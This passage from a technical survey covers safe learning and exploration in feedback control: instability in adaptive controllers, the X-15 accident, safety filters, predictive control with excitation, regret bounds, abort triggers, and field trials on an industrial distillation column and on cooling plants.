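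Disturbances at any frequency make the gains drift. The update rule multiplies the output error by the measured output and accumulates the product. A disturbance appears in both signals, so the product contains the square of the disturbance, which never averages to zero. Halving the disturbance at the output makes the drift four times slower but doesn't stop it.

In the assumed model, this drift would be harmless, since the plant 2/(s+1) stays stable however strong the negative feedback becomes. But the simulated plant becomes unstable when the feedback gain reaches about 17. The gain started at 0.65, and the output looked steady for much of the time that the gain was moving towards the limit.

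Rohrs and colleagues express this in terms of gain, the largest possible ratio of a response to its cause. They prove that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain when the error and the measured signals contain the same sinusoid, so this part of the loop has no finite equivalent of a peak gain.

The whole loop can be stable even when one part has infinite gain, as it was in the run with the set-point at 8 radians per second. Rohrs and colleagues call their argument for instability somewhat heuristic and support it with simulations. In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In the 1985 version, they accept using the algorithms where engineers can guarantee stable control by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

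### Replies from robust adaptive control

In a commentary published with the paper of Rohrs and colleagues, Åström argued that infinite gain was not the whole explanation. A constant set-point provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller adjusts two gains, so they can drift along a curve of equally good combinations until they reach an unstable one. A large enough low-frequency sinusoid would determine both gains and stop the drift. Åström recommended adding a perturbation or switching off the adaptation when the ordinary signals are not informative enough.

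*Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) had already found that excitation plays a major role in these failures. Rohrs and colleagues accept that excitation helps but warn that, even with it, the loop may tolerate only extremely small model errors. They also point out that the sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second made the loop unstable, even though it counts as sufficient excitation by the usual definition. The excitation has to be at frequencies where the model is accurate.

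This conflicts with the fixed-controller designs. Hu and colleagues' algorithm moves the probe's power to frequencies where the loop responds weakly. In many plants these are high frequencies, where unmodelled dynamics matter most. A probe that barely disturbs a fixed loop could therefore be a bad choice for a learning controller, although the published simulations of their method don't test this.

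The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes two responses to the instability examples. One is to analyse how much model error the original algorithms can tolerate, and the other is to modify the update rules to tolerate more. According to *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013), most responses from the 1980s and 1990s were qualitative or held only near a particular operating condition, and many relied on a sufficiently exciting set-point.

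Hussain and colleagues instead use *projection*, which keeps the adjustable parameters within a chosen region. They prove that all signals then stay bounded, whatever the set-point signal, for plants with one modelled state and unmodelled dynamics from a class that includes the example of Rohrs and colleagues. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani and colleagues obtained a related result for linear plants whose states can all be measured.

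These results address the instability examples, but a bounded output can still be far outside an operator's limit. Other researchers tried to find a finite gain for the whole adaptive loop, which would be closer to what the operator needs. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) reports that early gain bounds grew so quickly with uncertainty in the plant's parameters that they guaranteed only negligible robustness.

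### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller is the loss of an X-15, an American rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. Its Honeywell MH-96 control system adjusted its own gains in flight, keeping them close to the level at which the control loop would start to oscillate. It was supposed to reduce them as the air became denser and the control surfaces more effective.

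The investigation board concluded that the pilot, Michael Adams, lost control because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. An electrical disturbance earlier in the flight had also made the control system less effective and added to Adams's workload. The plane turned away from its flight path and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

According to NASA's histories of the programme, the plane came out of the spin, but the control system then began to oscillate. The oscillation prevented the system from lowering its pitch gain as the air grew denser. The pitching became increasingly violent until the plane broke up, killing Adams.

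This record supports the claim that the adaptive controller helped to destroy the plane after the spin, but not that adaptation caused the original loss of control. The accident resembles the saturation problem, in which a safety calculation relies on a correction that the system can no longer make. It is not an example of a controller retuning itself on uninformative data, because the MH-96 adjusted its gains without estimating a model of the aircraft.

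### Policies retrained in service

In reinforcement learning, the control rule is called a *policy* and is often a neural network with many adjustable weights. Such a policy is usually nonlinear even when its weights are fixed. A small probe can have almost no effect at one temperature and a large effect at another, for example if it pushes the output across the level at which the policy switches to full cooling. The incremental gain can still bound the effect while the weights stay fixed, but updating them makes that bound out of date.

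Many algorithms also explore by changing the policy instead of adding a signal to its output. Suppose an algorithm in the running example randomly raises or lowers the gain of 0.8 by 0.4. This changes the command by 0.4 times the output's distance from its set-point. The change is only 0.012 when that distance is 0.03, but it is 0.08 when noise has increased the distance to 0.20. This exploration is strongest when the output is already close to the alarm, and no fixed probe limit describes it.

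Each update also changes the data the policy receives next. Records from a well-regulated room contain few high temperatures, so if an update lets the room get warmer, the policy has to act where it has had the least training. Several models of the plant may also fit the old records but give different predictions at those higher temperatures.

Learning about the plant is still possible under such policies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Non-asymptotic System Identification for Linear Systems with Nonlinear Policies*, study a linear plant under a policy that may be nonlinear, change with time and depend on the whole history. If independent random probes are added to the input, the estimation error shrinks roughly as

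(largest size of the state and input) × √(number of states and inputs) / (size of the probe × √(number of samples)).

The error depends on the probe and the number of samples in the same way as for a linear policy, so four times as much data still halves it. However, Li and colleagues assume that the states and inputs stay bounded, so an operator needs a separate safety argument before using the result. They also note earlier work in which independent random probes could not identify some nonlinear plants efficiently.

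A larger neural network doesn't necessarily make the loop safer. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for an adaptive controller when the part of the plant missing from its model stays below a threshold. A deeper or wider network can reduce the missing part, but it can also make the model's output more sensitive to its inputs, which lowers the threshold. Which effect is larger for a particular network remains an open question.

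The risk to policies retrained in service has so far been inferred from the mechanisms they share with adaptive controllers. Rohrs and colleagues demonstrated drift and instability in simulations with two adjustable gains, and the X-15 flew with a much simpler rule than a neural network. A short test with frozen weights would miss the same failures in a retrained policy, but an operator can test for them in a simulator by letting the policy keep learning through long quiet periods, then introducing a disturbance or a probe.

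## Keeping a bound while the controller learns

An engineer can restrict a learning controller's changes so that the peak-gain bound still applies between one change and the next, or give up that bound and check each input before it reaches the plant. The methods below are ordered from the tightest restriction on the learner to the loosest.

### Freezing the controller between updates

The most restrictive method lets the controller change only between batches of data. For each batch, the engineer sizes the probe for the largest peak gain across the set of plausible models. The new data then rule out some of those models. The engineer picks a new controller, tests it on every remaining model, and rejects it if any of them gives an unstable loop or too large a peak gain. If the controller passes, the engineer switches to it and resizes the probe.

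In the earlier example where a − 0.8b is known to be 0.5, a batch of 100 samples narrowed the range of b from 0.30–0.70 to 0.42–0.58. The table compares four possible gains before and after that batch, with a deviation limit of 0.1.

| Gain | Worst peak gain before | Largest safe probe before | Worst peak gain after | Largest safe probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (present controller) | 1.40 | 0.071 | 1.16 | 0.086 |
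| 1.8 | 0.88 | 0.114 | 0.63 | 0.159 |
| 2.47 | 2.10 | 0.048 | 1.09 | 0.092 |
| 3.3 | Unstable if b exceeds 0.6 | None | 11.6 | 0.009 |

The controller in the previous section chose the gain of 3.3 from uninformative records. After the batch, 3.3 would pass a test for stability alone, but its peak gain makes it almost useless. A gain of 1.8 nearly doubles the safe probe, and a second batch of 100 samples at that gain would reduce the standard error of b from 0.042 to about 0.015.

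The deviation needs a new definition while the controller is learning. If the nominal run uses the same sequence of controllers as the real one but no probe, the two gains are equal at every moment and the troublesome term in the deviation equation vanishes. The bound then covers the probe's direct effect on the system, but not its indirect effect through the engineer's choice of controllers.

In larger plants, each controller also has to stay in place for the holding time described earlier. Capping the size of each gain change helps too. Raising the gain from 0.8 to 1.8 while the output is 0.2 from its set-point moves the command by 0.2 at once, whereas gain steps of 0.2 move it by at most 0.04 each. The engineer also has to test the intermediate controllers, because a mixture of two stabilising controllers may itself be unstable.

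Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, avoid this problem by describing a controller through the covariance of the states and inputs it should produce. Mixtures of acceptable covariances are also acceptable, so their algorithm can move from the old target to the new one in many small steps. It computes a new target only when the determinant of the accumulated data matrix doubles. With two coefficients and steady excitation, this happens each time the record grows by 41 per cent. Starting from 100 samples, the cooling loop would get about 20 updates in a month.

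Holding a controller for a whole segment doesn't by itself keep the output within a limit. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes the controller only at the start of each segment, partly to avoid oscillations from frequent updates. The algorithm randomly draws a guess at each candidate controller's performance, using the probabilities that the data support, and runs the candidate that looks best under that guess. It needs an existing controller to build the candidates from but almost no knowledge of the plant. Zheng and colleagues prove that the state stays bounded in mean square. This is much weaker than an output limit, because an output whose mean squared distance from its set-point is 0.01 could still be more than 0.25 away in up to 16 per cent of samples. An engineer who must keep the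 output within alarm limits would still have to test each drawn controller against the plausible set.

### Predictive control with built-in excitation

Predictive controllers such as Liu and Khosravi's replan their next few inputs at every sample, so they have no fixed gain for a probe to alter. Their safety depends only on the inputs planned from the plant's present state, so they can also update their model at every sample. However, they take over the plant's whole input.

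The same optimisation can also produce the excitation. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, use a typical form, in which the planner minimises

(control cost) − γ log det(information + ηI).

The information matrix adds up how strongly the planned states and inputs would reveal each unknown parameter. Its determinant is large only if the plan provides information about all the parameters, so measuring one of them very well doesn't earn the whole reward. The weight γ sets how much control cost can be traded for information, and the small constant η keeps the logarithm finite.

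The cooling loop shows what the weight does. Suppose the output is at its set-point, b is estimated as 0.5, and P is the information about b so far (one over the square of its standard error). A probe d moves the next output by 0.5d and adds d²/0.0009 to the information. Looking one step ahead, the planner minimises

0.25d² − γ ln(P + d²/0.0009),

and the solution is d² = 4γ − 0.0009P, or no probe at all if that is negative. Probing therefore stops when the standard error of b reaches 0.015/√γ.

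Reducing the standard error to 0.02 requires a weight γ of about 0.56. If the standard error starts at 0.1, the formula gives a first probe of 1.47, which would move the output by 0.73. With probes limited to 0.1, the planner instead probes at that limit for 216 samples, or 1 hour and 48 minutes, and then stops. In this example, the limit sets the size of the probes, and γ determines how long probing lasts.

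The constraints must guarantee safety, as they do in Liu and Khosravi's scheme, because the reward term does not. Naveed and colleagues' exploratory plans respect their limits only for the current parameter estimate, so the plans need a separate check afterwards.

A badly chosen weight can also make control worse. Naveed and colleagues simulated a racing car with unknown friction between its tyres and the track. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 2 on the information reward, a lap took 80.4, 77.9 and 81.6 seconds. Without that reward, the car updated its model only from ordinary driving and took 77.1 seconds. The largest weight gave the most precise friction estimate and the slowest lap. Racing involves hard cornering and braking, however, so it provides far better data than a cooling loop at its set-point, where passive updating could leave b unknown indefinitely.

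### Checking every input against a way back

A *safety filter* lets the learner propose any input, by any method, but applies the input only if the plant could still return afterwards to a region where a trusted backup controller keeps it safe.

The earlier saturation example, with a = 1.1, b = 0.3 and commands limited to 0.06 in either direction, shows why checking the next output isn't enough. Treat the coefficients as known and let the noise never exceed 0.005. At full cooling the output follows

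y(t+1) = 1.1 y(t) − 0.018 + noise,

so the backup is sure to stop a rise only from temperatures up to 0.13.

The output is now 0.11, and the learner proposes an exploratory warming command of 0.05. The next output would be 0.136, or 0.141 with the worst noise. Both values are far below the alarm level of 0.25, but from 0.141 even full cooling could leave the output at 0.142 one sample later, and rising. The filter therefore rejects the proposal and applies the backup's command, which is full cooling. It would have accepted a command of 0.01, because the next output would have been at most 0.129. At an output of 0.11, the filter accepts any command from −0.06 to 0.013. If the coefficients were uncertain, the filter would repeat the check for every plausible pair.

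A simpler design switches to the backup whenever the output leaves a fixed region. The region has to be small enough that one bad command at its edge can't carry the output past 0.13. Here the backup would have to take over at 0.097, whereas the filter allows the learner to operate up to 0.13 with suitable commands.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues) allows the return to the safe region to take several steps. At each sample, the algorithm searches for a sequence of inputs that keeps every state that is plausible under the model within the limits and brings all the plausible final states into the safe region. If it finds one, it applies the first input. If not, it continues with the last sequence it found, which still leads back to the safe region, and hands over to the backup controller when that sequence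 runs out.

Longer returns help when the operator trusts only a small region. If the trusted region in the example extended only to 0.05, allowing ten steps for the return would let the output reach 0.099. But while the model is still being learned, its predictions become less certain with each step. When Koller and colleagues explored a simulated pendulum with return plans of one to five steps, four steps gave the best result, and five made the algorithm too cautious.

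Their theorem states that, with a chosen probability, the plant stays within its limits for the whole operation. Many methods guarantee this only for each step separately. The theorem assumes that the plant has no random disturbances, that the planner knows the exact state, and that the model's confidence intervals hold at all times. Heat from a burst of work on the servers would violate the first assumption.

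The simulations don't fully test the theorem. Koller and colleagues set the confidence intervals at two standard deviations, which is narrower than the theory requires. They also designed the backup controllers from the true equations of the simulated plants, which a real operator wouldn't have. The simulations do show that the return plan matters. When a cart had to balance a pole while moving along a rail, a version without the return plan crashed in many runs, and in nearly all runs when it planned only five steps ahead.

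A filter that just picks the safe input closest to the proposal can also leave the learner stuck. In an example from Koller and colleagues, a system starts at 0 and can move one step left or right, or stay. Moving left gives the highest reward but is unsafe. Moving right is safe and gives half as much. The safe action closest to "left" is "stay", so the system stays at 0 forever and gets no reward. Koller and colleagues avoid this by planning for performance and safety together, requiring both plans to start with the same input.

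### Exploring only when a backup and a budget allow it

Naveed and colleagues treat each piece of exploration as a separate decision. For each new plan, their planner generates several exploratory manoeuvres of different lengths and pairs each one with a backup that does the ordinary task over the same period. It discards a pair if either member fails the safety check, or if the predicted cost of exploring exceeds that of the backup by more than what remains of a fixed budget. From the remaining pairs, it carries out the exploratory manoeuvre with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, after applying a discount to longer ones. If no pair remains, the system follows a backup or continues with its previous plan.

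In the strict version, every manoeuvre has to end inside a tube of states from which the backup is safe for all plausible parameters and disturbances. The theorem applies only if a feasible backup exists at every replanning time, which the engineer has to establish separately. The backup also runs only until the mission ends, for example when a drone reaches its goal. A cooling plant has no such end, so it would need a backup that works indefinitely.

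The table compares completion times in seconds for three simulated drone flights with unknown air drag and one lap by the racing car.

| Test | No learning | Learning from ordinary operation | Information reward | Verified exploration within a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, course 1 | 18.68 | 10.78 | 13.98 | 9.96 |
| Drone, course 2 | 16.00 | 11.76 | 11.96 | 11.64 |
| Drone, course 3 | 15.94 | 11.70 | 11.92 | 11.54 |
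| Racing car | 244.85 | 77.10 | 77.90 | 76.40 |

Most of the improvement comes from updating the model. Deliberate exploration saved another 8 per cent on the first course and about 1 per cent in the other tests. Each saving is reported as a single figure, with no indication of how much it would vary between runs. The planner used at most a twelfth of its budget in any test, so the tests give little evidence of what happens when the budget runs short.

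The racing car used a weaker safety check. The planner simulated each manoeuvre 1,000 times with random values of friction and disturbance, counted the failures, and calculated an upper confidence bound on the probability of failure. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, it accepted a manoeuvre that had failed in 22 simulations and had a bound of 4.1 per cent. When the car carried it out, the tyre forces exceeded their limit. They also exceeded it with a tolerance of 10 per cent, but not with 1 per cent.

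Naveed and colleagues regard these violations as consistent with the permitted risk, but the risk on the actual track may have been higher. The plausible friction values at that moment were 0.45 to 0.58, and the true value was 0.45, the slipperiest in the range. If the 22 failures were the simulations with the lowest friction, the manoeuvre was safe on average over the plausible range but almost certain to fail on the actual track. A probability averaged over models is unreliable when the real plant is at the edge of the set.

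The certificate also covers only one decision, so the operator again has to divide the total risk among all the decisions in a run.

### An output limit permits large deviations

Predictive controllers, filters and backups all limit the state or the output, but not how far exploration moves the plant from its normal behaviour. A filter with a limit of 0.25 degrees would let a learner hold the room 0.2 degrees too warm for a week, as long as the temperature could still be brought back. If a product loses quality with every deviation from the set-point, that week could be expensive even though no alarm sounded.

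Naveed and colleagues' budget is the closest substitute for a deviation limit, since it compares exploring with not exploring over the same period. But it limits only the predicted extra cost. Naveed and colleagues state that bounding the real extra cost, which depends on the unknown parameters and disturbances, would take further assumptions. An operator can also set a tighter output limit during exploration than during normal operation.

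### Forecasting the whole learning process

A less restrictive approach does not constrain the learner but predicts where the system will go as it learns, as Capone and colleagues do with simulated confidence regions. This method does not block unsafe inputs, so the engineer has to compare the region with the output limit before switching the learning on, and change the learning rule if the region is too large.

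To check only whether the output will cross a limit, an engineer needs far fewer simulations than the confidence regions require, and can use them as Naveed and colleagues do to test a manoeuvre. If none of 299 simulated learning runs crosses the limit, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such runs would. This figure is an average over the assumed distribution of plants, as with the racing car. It holds only if the engineer fixed the learning rule before running the simulations, because adjusting the rule until every run passes would invalidate it.

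### What learning under constraints costs

*Regret* measures how much performance a controller loses because the plant is unknown at the start. It is the controller's total cost over T samples minus the expected cost of the best fixed linear controller that could be designed for the known plant under the same limits. The cost is a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per sample tends to zero.

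For plants without output limits, the best possible regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. With limits, earlier algorithms for plants with several states had reached only T^(2/3). A rough calculation, leaving out constants, reproduces both rates. A random probe of size s adds about s² to the regret per sample, or Ts² over T samples, and leaves an estimation error of about 1/(s√T). Without limits, the control objective is flat around its minimum, so the regret from a small controller error is proportional to the square of that error and totals about 1/s² over the run. The sum Ts² + 1/s² is smallest when s² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

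An output limit can stop the controller short of that flat minimum. The controller then has to keep a margin from the limit proportional to its estimation error, so the loss is proportional to the error rather than to its square. The sum becomes Ts² + √T/s, whose smallest value grows as T^(2/3).

Hutchinson and colleagues prove that √T regret is possible with limits too. Their algorithm looks for the target covariance with the lowest objective value that at least one plausible plant would allow, which is an optimistic choice and may be unsafe. It then mixes this target with the covariance of a known safe controller until the result meets the limits despite the remaining uncertainty. The safety margin depends on the uncertainty in the directions the controller uses, and using a direction provides data about it, so this uncertainty, summed over the run, grows only logarithmically. Going from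 1,000 samples to a million increases √T regret about 32-fold, compared with 100-fold under the earlier rate.

The two rates apply to slightly different problems. The earlier algorithms assumed bounded noise and kept the limits for every possible disturbance. Hutchinson and colleagues allow Gaussian noise and require only that each limit holds with probability 1 − δ at each sample. For the cooling loop, a δ of 1 per cent would permit about 29 alarms a day. An operator who accepts one a month needs a δ of about 0.00001. The output's standard deviation then has to stay below 0.059 instead of 0.107. The proof also becomes less useful, because both the constant in front of √T and the minimum run length can grow as a power of 1/δ.

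The theorem also requires a constant linear plant, a fully measured state, noise of known covariance and a known bound on the size of the plant's coefficients. It needs a known controller that stabilises the plant and meets every limit with some margin. Saligrama's impossibility result doesn't apply to such a plant, because the plant's margin recovers after each exploratory input. The main text reports no experiments. For an operator, the theorem is mainly evidence that output limits need not add much to the performance lost while learning in the long run. It doesn't give a usable figure for a particular plant.

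An algorithm can have a regret bound without approaching the best controller. The bound of Zheng and colleagues has one part that decays exponentially and another that stays constant in every segment. The constant part is there because the best controller may lie outside the family that their algorithm searches. If it is not zero, the bound on total regret grows linearly with the length of the run.

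### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | Needed beforehand | What it limits | Failure left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller with batch updates | A known controller that is stable for every plausible model | Direct effect of the probe on the output | The plant lies outside the plausible set or changes during a batch |
| Predictive control with an information reward | A plausible model set, a fallback rule and a fast enough solver | Output and input | A wrong model set, or a weight that pays too much for information |
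| Safety filter or backup policy | A backup controller, its safe region and reliable error bounds | State and input | The backup fails on the real plant, or the output stays close to its limit for a long time |
| Forecast of the learning process | A distribution over plants and the exact learning rule | Nothing during operation | A real plant that the distribution makes unlikely |
| Regret-optimal constrained control | A safe controller with some margin, Gaussian noise and a long run | Chance of a violation at each sample, and total cost | Short runs, nonlinear or changing plants, and clusters of violations |

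Batch updating inside a safety filter makes sense for a plant that already has a trusted controller. The check between batches rejects controllers with a large peak gain, which the filter alone would let run until the output neared its limit. The filter protects against large disturbances, which a deviation limit does not account for. But if both rely on the same set of plausible models, an error in that set can make both fail at once, so the backup should be a controller already proven on the real plant.

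## Monitoring and aborting the experiment, and what tests on real plants found

Every bound so far relies on a model, a recorded controller setting or a backup designed beforehand, and any of these can be wrong. The engineer therefore has to keep checking them against measurements during the experiment and stop the probe when the measurements disagree with them.

### The record before the probe

The procedure starts with a *baseline*, a record of the loop with the probe switched off. In the running example, 200 samples (100 minutes) give the loop factor a − 0.8b with a standard error of 0.06, and the size of the noise to within about 5 per cent. A full day of samples reduces these errors to 0.016 and 1.3 per cent. It also captures the daily rise and fall in server load, which a shorter record can miss.

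The baseline may show that the plant doesn't need an experiment. Engineers often plan one because control has got worse, but Mesbah, Bombois and colleagues (2015), in *Least costly closed-loop performance diagnosis and plant re-identification*, point out that most such losses come from changed disturbances or from faulty sensors and actuators. They propose a short diagnostic experiment with a weak probe. They first define the set of all plants that the present controller would still control well, then use the diagnostic data to fit a rough model of the current plant. If the model lies inside the set, the engineer attributes the loss to changed disturbances and can leave the controller alone or retune it. If it lies outside, the engineer runs a full identification experiment and reuses the diagnostic data. The engineer chooses the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed changes, which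 determine how much probing the diagnosis needs.

In the running example, the baseline alone is often enough to identify the cause of a change. Suppose the variance of the return-air temperature has doubled. Busier servers could cause this by raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.03 to 0.042. A sticking valve that cuts b from 0.5 to 0.14 would also double the variance, because the loop would then keep 0.79 of each error instead of 0.5. An engineer can easily tell these two causes apart with 200 samples.

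### Starting below the computed amplitude

The computed amplitude is safe only if the engineer's information is right, so the first probe should be a fraction of it. If the deviation limit is 0.15, the engineer might begin with a probe computed for a limit of 0.05. In the earlier example of an unrecorded cut in the controller gain, this probe would move the output by at most 0.08 instead of 0.25.

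After 100 samples with a probe of 0.05, the standard error of b is 0.06. If the estimate of b is 0.5 and the loop factor is still 0.5, a value of b two standard errors higher gives a peak gain of 1.24, so the engineer can double the probe to 0.10. Another 100 samples reduce the standard error to 0.027, which allows a probe of about 0.135. The first two stages take 100 minutes, but their data are also used to fit the final model.

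The average size of the deviation can be measured during these stages, even though no sensor can show the deviation at a given moment. If the probe is independent of the noise, the variances of their effects add. In the running example, the baseline variance is 0.0012, and a fast binary probe of 0.15 should raise it to 0.0087. A much larger rise means that the loop responds more strongly than the model predicts, or that the noise has changed since the baseline was measured.

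### What should trigger an abort

Conventional identification tests rely on people to notice problems. *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process* (2023) notes that during step tests, operators have to monitor the disturbed process while they collect data. *Case Depropaniser* describes three days of step tests on a distillation column, with normal operation at night. Automatic triggers make a longer, gentler experiment practical, but the engineer has to set each one to react to real faults without stopping normal runs.

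The most direct check is the *residual*, the difference between the measured output and the model's prediction one sample earlier. With ỹ for the measured output, the residual in the running example is

r(t+1) = ỹ(t+1) − 0.5 ỹ(t) − 0.5 d(t).

If the model is right, its predictions differ from the measurements only by noise, with a standard deviation of 0.03. An abort threshold of three standard deviations would then cause a false abort about once every three hours. A threshold of four standard deviations, or 0.12, would cause one about every five days.

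Such a threshold catches a sudden fault but is slow to reveal a wrong model. Suppose b is really 0.7 and the loop factor is still 0.5, so that a probe of 0.15 can cause a deviation of 0.21. Each residual then shifts by only 0.03, and one would take about six hours on average to cross the threshold. The engineer can find the error much faster by multiplying each residual by the sign of the preceding probe and averaging the results. Over 40 samples, the average is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.005. A threshold of four standard errors detects the model error within 20 minutes in about 99 per cent of runs.

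A threshold on the output should allow for the probe's expected effect. If the engineer sets it at 0.20, a little below the alarm level of 0.25, a healthy experiment with a random probe of 0.146 will cross it about once every 165 samples, or every 80 minutes. Subtracting the computed deviation from the output first gives an estimate of the nominal output, which should look like the baseline. Chance alone rarely takes this estimate beyond 0.14, which is four standard deviations of the baseline. The alarm on the raw temperature must stay active because the computed deviation may be wrong.

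The actuator trigger has to act before saturation, because switching off the probe once the actuator has saturated may not help. The engineer should abort the experiment when the total command comes within a chosen margin of the actuator's limit. Comparing the commanded valve position with the measured one also reveals a valve that sticks partway.

A changed controller is the easiest fault to detect because the controller's input and command are both recorded. In the running example, the command before the probe is added to it should equal exactly −0.8 times the measured output. If someone lowers the gain to 0.4, a measured output of 0.05 produces a command of −0.02 instead of −0.04, and a program that checks the command can stop the probe at once. The same change shifts the residual by only 0.01, far too little to notice in one sample.

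### What an abort achieves

Once the probe stops, the existing deviation decays at a rate set by the loop. In the running example it halves at each sample, whereas a slow loop with a pole at 0.98 retains 98 per cent of it per sample.

| Samples after the probe stops | Deviation left, running example | Deviation left, slow loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
| 34 | Practically none | 50% |
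| 170 | Practically none | 3% |

With one sample every 30 seconds, the first loop recovers in 2.5 minutes and the second in 85 minutes. Until a loop recovers, any new disturbance acts on an output that is already displaced.

Delays make this worse because the deviation can keep growing after the probe stops. Suppose that in a slow loop the deviation follows

δ(t+1) = 0.98 δ(t) + 0.04 d(t−10),

but the engineer believes that the coefficient of the probe is 0.02. A constant probe of 0.15, which should approach a deviation of 0.15, actually heads for 0.30. If the abort comes when the true deviation reaches 0.15, the ten probe values still on their way push it to 0.18. To keep it within 0.15, the engineer has to stop the probe at 0.116. The computed deviation would be only 0.058 at that point, so the trigger has to use the measured output, and noise then requires a further margin.

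The abort can also move the output. If the controller acts on the accumulated error and has cancelled a constant probe, the cancelling command is still in place when the probe disappears. With the controller from the earlier example, the output then moves by 0.65 times the probe's size in the opposite direction before it recovers. The peak-gain bound covers this movement because it includes probes that drop to zero. Fading the probe out reduces the movement but takes longer, so it suits a planned ending better than an emergency.

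If the controller is learning, the abort has to stop the learning and restore the last trusted controller as well as stop the probe, because the learning may have raised the gain too far. At a gain of 3.3, as in the earlier example of retuning on uninformative data, 24 per cent of the deviation remains after five samples instead of 3 per cent. At 5.8, the deviation doubles at every sample, even after the probe stops. The engineer should also rehearse the whole sequence at low amplitude, since an untested abort may contain a mistake.

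### Predictive control on an industrial distillation column

In *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control with excitation (MPC-X)*, Larsson, Rojas and colleagues (2015) tested a predictive controller with built-in excitation on an industrial distillation column during normal operation. Besides its usual task, the controller must produce data accurate enough to design a good new controller.

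The column, a depropanizer, has 56 trays and separates hydrocarbons with up to three carbon atoms from heavier ones at Sasol's synthetic fuels refinery in Secunda, South Africa. Guidi, Larsson and colleagues (2014) describe its limits in *Autonomous Maintenance of Advanced Process Control*. The temperature at the bottom must stay below 88 °C to keep out four-carbon impurities. The pressure difference between top and bottom should be close to 40 kPa but no higher, because the column floods above that. If the total pressure gets too high, the plant burns off gas, which is called flaring. The column works best near these limits, which leaves little room for a probe, so the team tried the method on a detailed simulator before using it on the column.

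Hjalmarsson (2018), in *Active Application Oriented Learning of Complex Dynamical Systems with Application to MPC*, plots results from one plant experiment over about 1,250 minutes, or nearly 21 hours. The controller excited the two inputs that matter most, the share of the feed drawn off at the side and the pressure difference. It did not excite a third input, which the operators changed by hand during the run. The experimenters set the level of excitation by hand.

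| | Before the model update | After the model update |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of four-carbon content in the side draw (ppm²) | 95,000 | 36,000 |
| Standard deviation (ppm) | 308 | 190 |
| Variance of four-carbon content in the feed, relative to the first period | 1.00 | 1.09 |

The product became steadier even though the feed became slightly less steady, so a steadier feed doesn't explain the improvement. However, the controller was working badly beforehand because the experimenters had deliberately altered its model. The result shows that the method can repair a damaged model during production, but the test didn't measure how much it would improve a controller that had aged naturally.

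Larsson and colleagues report that performance improved after the update in all their experiments, though they had some implementation problems. The method's models don't describe the disturbances, which are large on a column with a varying feed and can therefore bias the estimates. People also set the excitation manually, judging how much disturbance the column could tolerate, so the experiment did not test whether an algorithm could enforce a deviation limit by itself.

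Hjalmarsson also presents a simulation of water tanks that shows more clearly why an experiment should aim at a useful controller. The method that did so needed 82 samples, while one that required only persistent excitation needed 211. It moved the output more at each sample, with a variance of 0.146 against 0.120, but its variance multiplied by duration was less than half as large.

*Case Studies on the Combined Identification and Offset-Free Control of Chemical Processes* reports a test at Eastman Chemical's site in Kingsport, Tennessee, on a process that already had a predictive controller. A model from a closed-loop experiment replaced the old step-response model, and the controlled variables followed their targets more closely. Because the old model had been in use at the plant, this is better evidence of everyday value than an improvement over a deliberately damaged model. The experiment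 was also simple enough to appeal to the engineers who ran the plant, which may not be true of more elaborate designs.

### Learning controllers in cooling plants

Lazic and colleagues built a controller from three hours of exploration, and it cost less to run than both the existing PID controllers and controllers built on data without exploration. They took their safe input ranges from records of past operation, which a new building does not have.

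Later trials tested the learning on plants with more varied demand. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live experiments at two sites, conducted with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the smaller saving was at a university's chiller plant and the larger in a mixed-use commercial building. Both sites are harder to control than a data centre because demand changes with the number of people present and the plant has many chillers to coordinate.

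These trials involved less online learning than the name suggests. The agent learned from existing records because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. It then worked at the supervisory level, choosing the permitted action with the lowest predicted energy use and occasionally exploring where its predictions were uncertain. The savings therefore come from both better planning and a little exploration, and they are little evidence of how far the exploration moved the temperatures. It is also impossible to tell from them whether the building would have done as well with a good model and no exploration.

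The March 2026 survey classifies these trials as two field experiments, not as a broad, lasting deployment. It also does not count the cooling of Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public first-hand source shows that the controller is not simply predictive control. The boundary between the two is blurred, as Lazic and colleagues use both terms for the same system. Operators need to know whether the controller changes its rule in service, which they can't tell from either term.

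### A vehicle heat pump, simulated and measured

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tested exploration on the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin. Their agent searches for the most efficient *subcooling*, which is how many degrees the liquid refrigerant is below its condensing temperature. More subcooling raises the pressure after the compressor, and that pressure must stay below a limit. The agent changes only the set-point, while ordinary feedback controllers keep running underneath.

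The agent starts from a setting known to be safe and tries half a degree either way to find out which direction raises the pressure. A Gaussian process then estimates how good each setting is, and the agent tries uncertain settings that could still be the best. When it moves towards the pressure limit, a *barrier function* reduces its steps. The function B grows as the remaining distance h to the limit shrinks:

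B = −(1/ζ) ln[γh / (1 + γh)].

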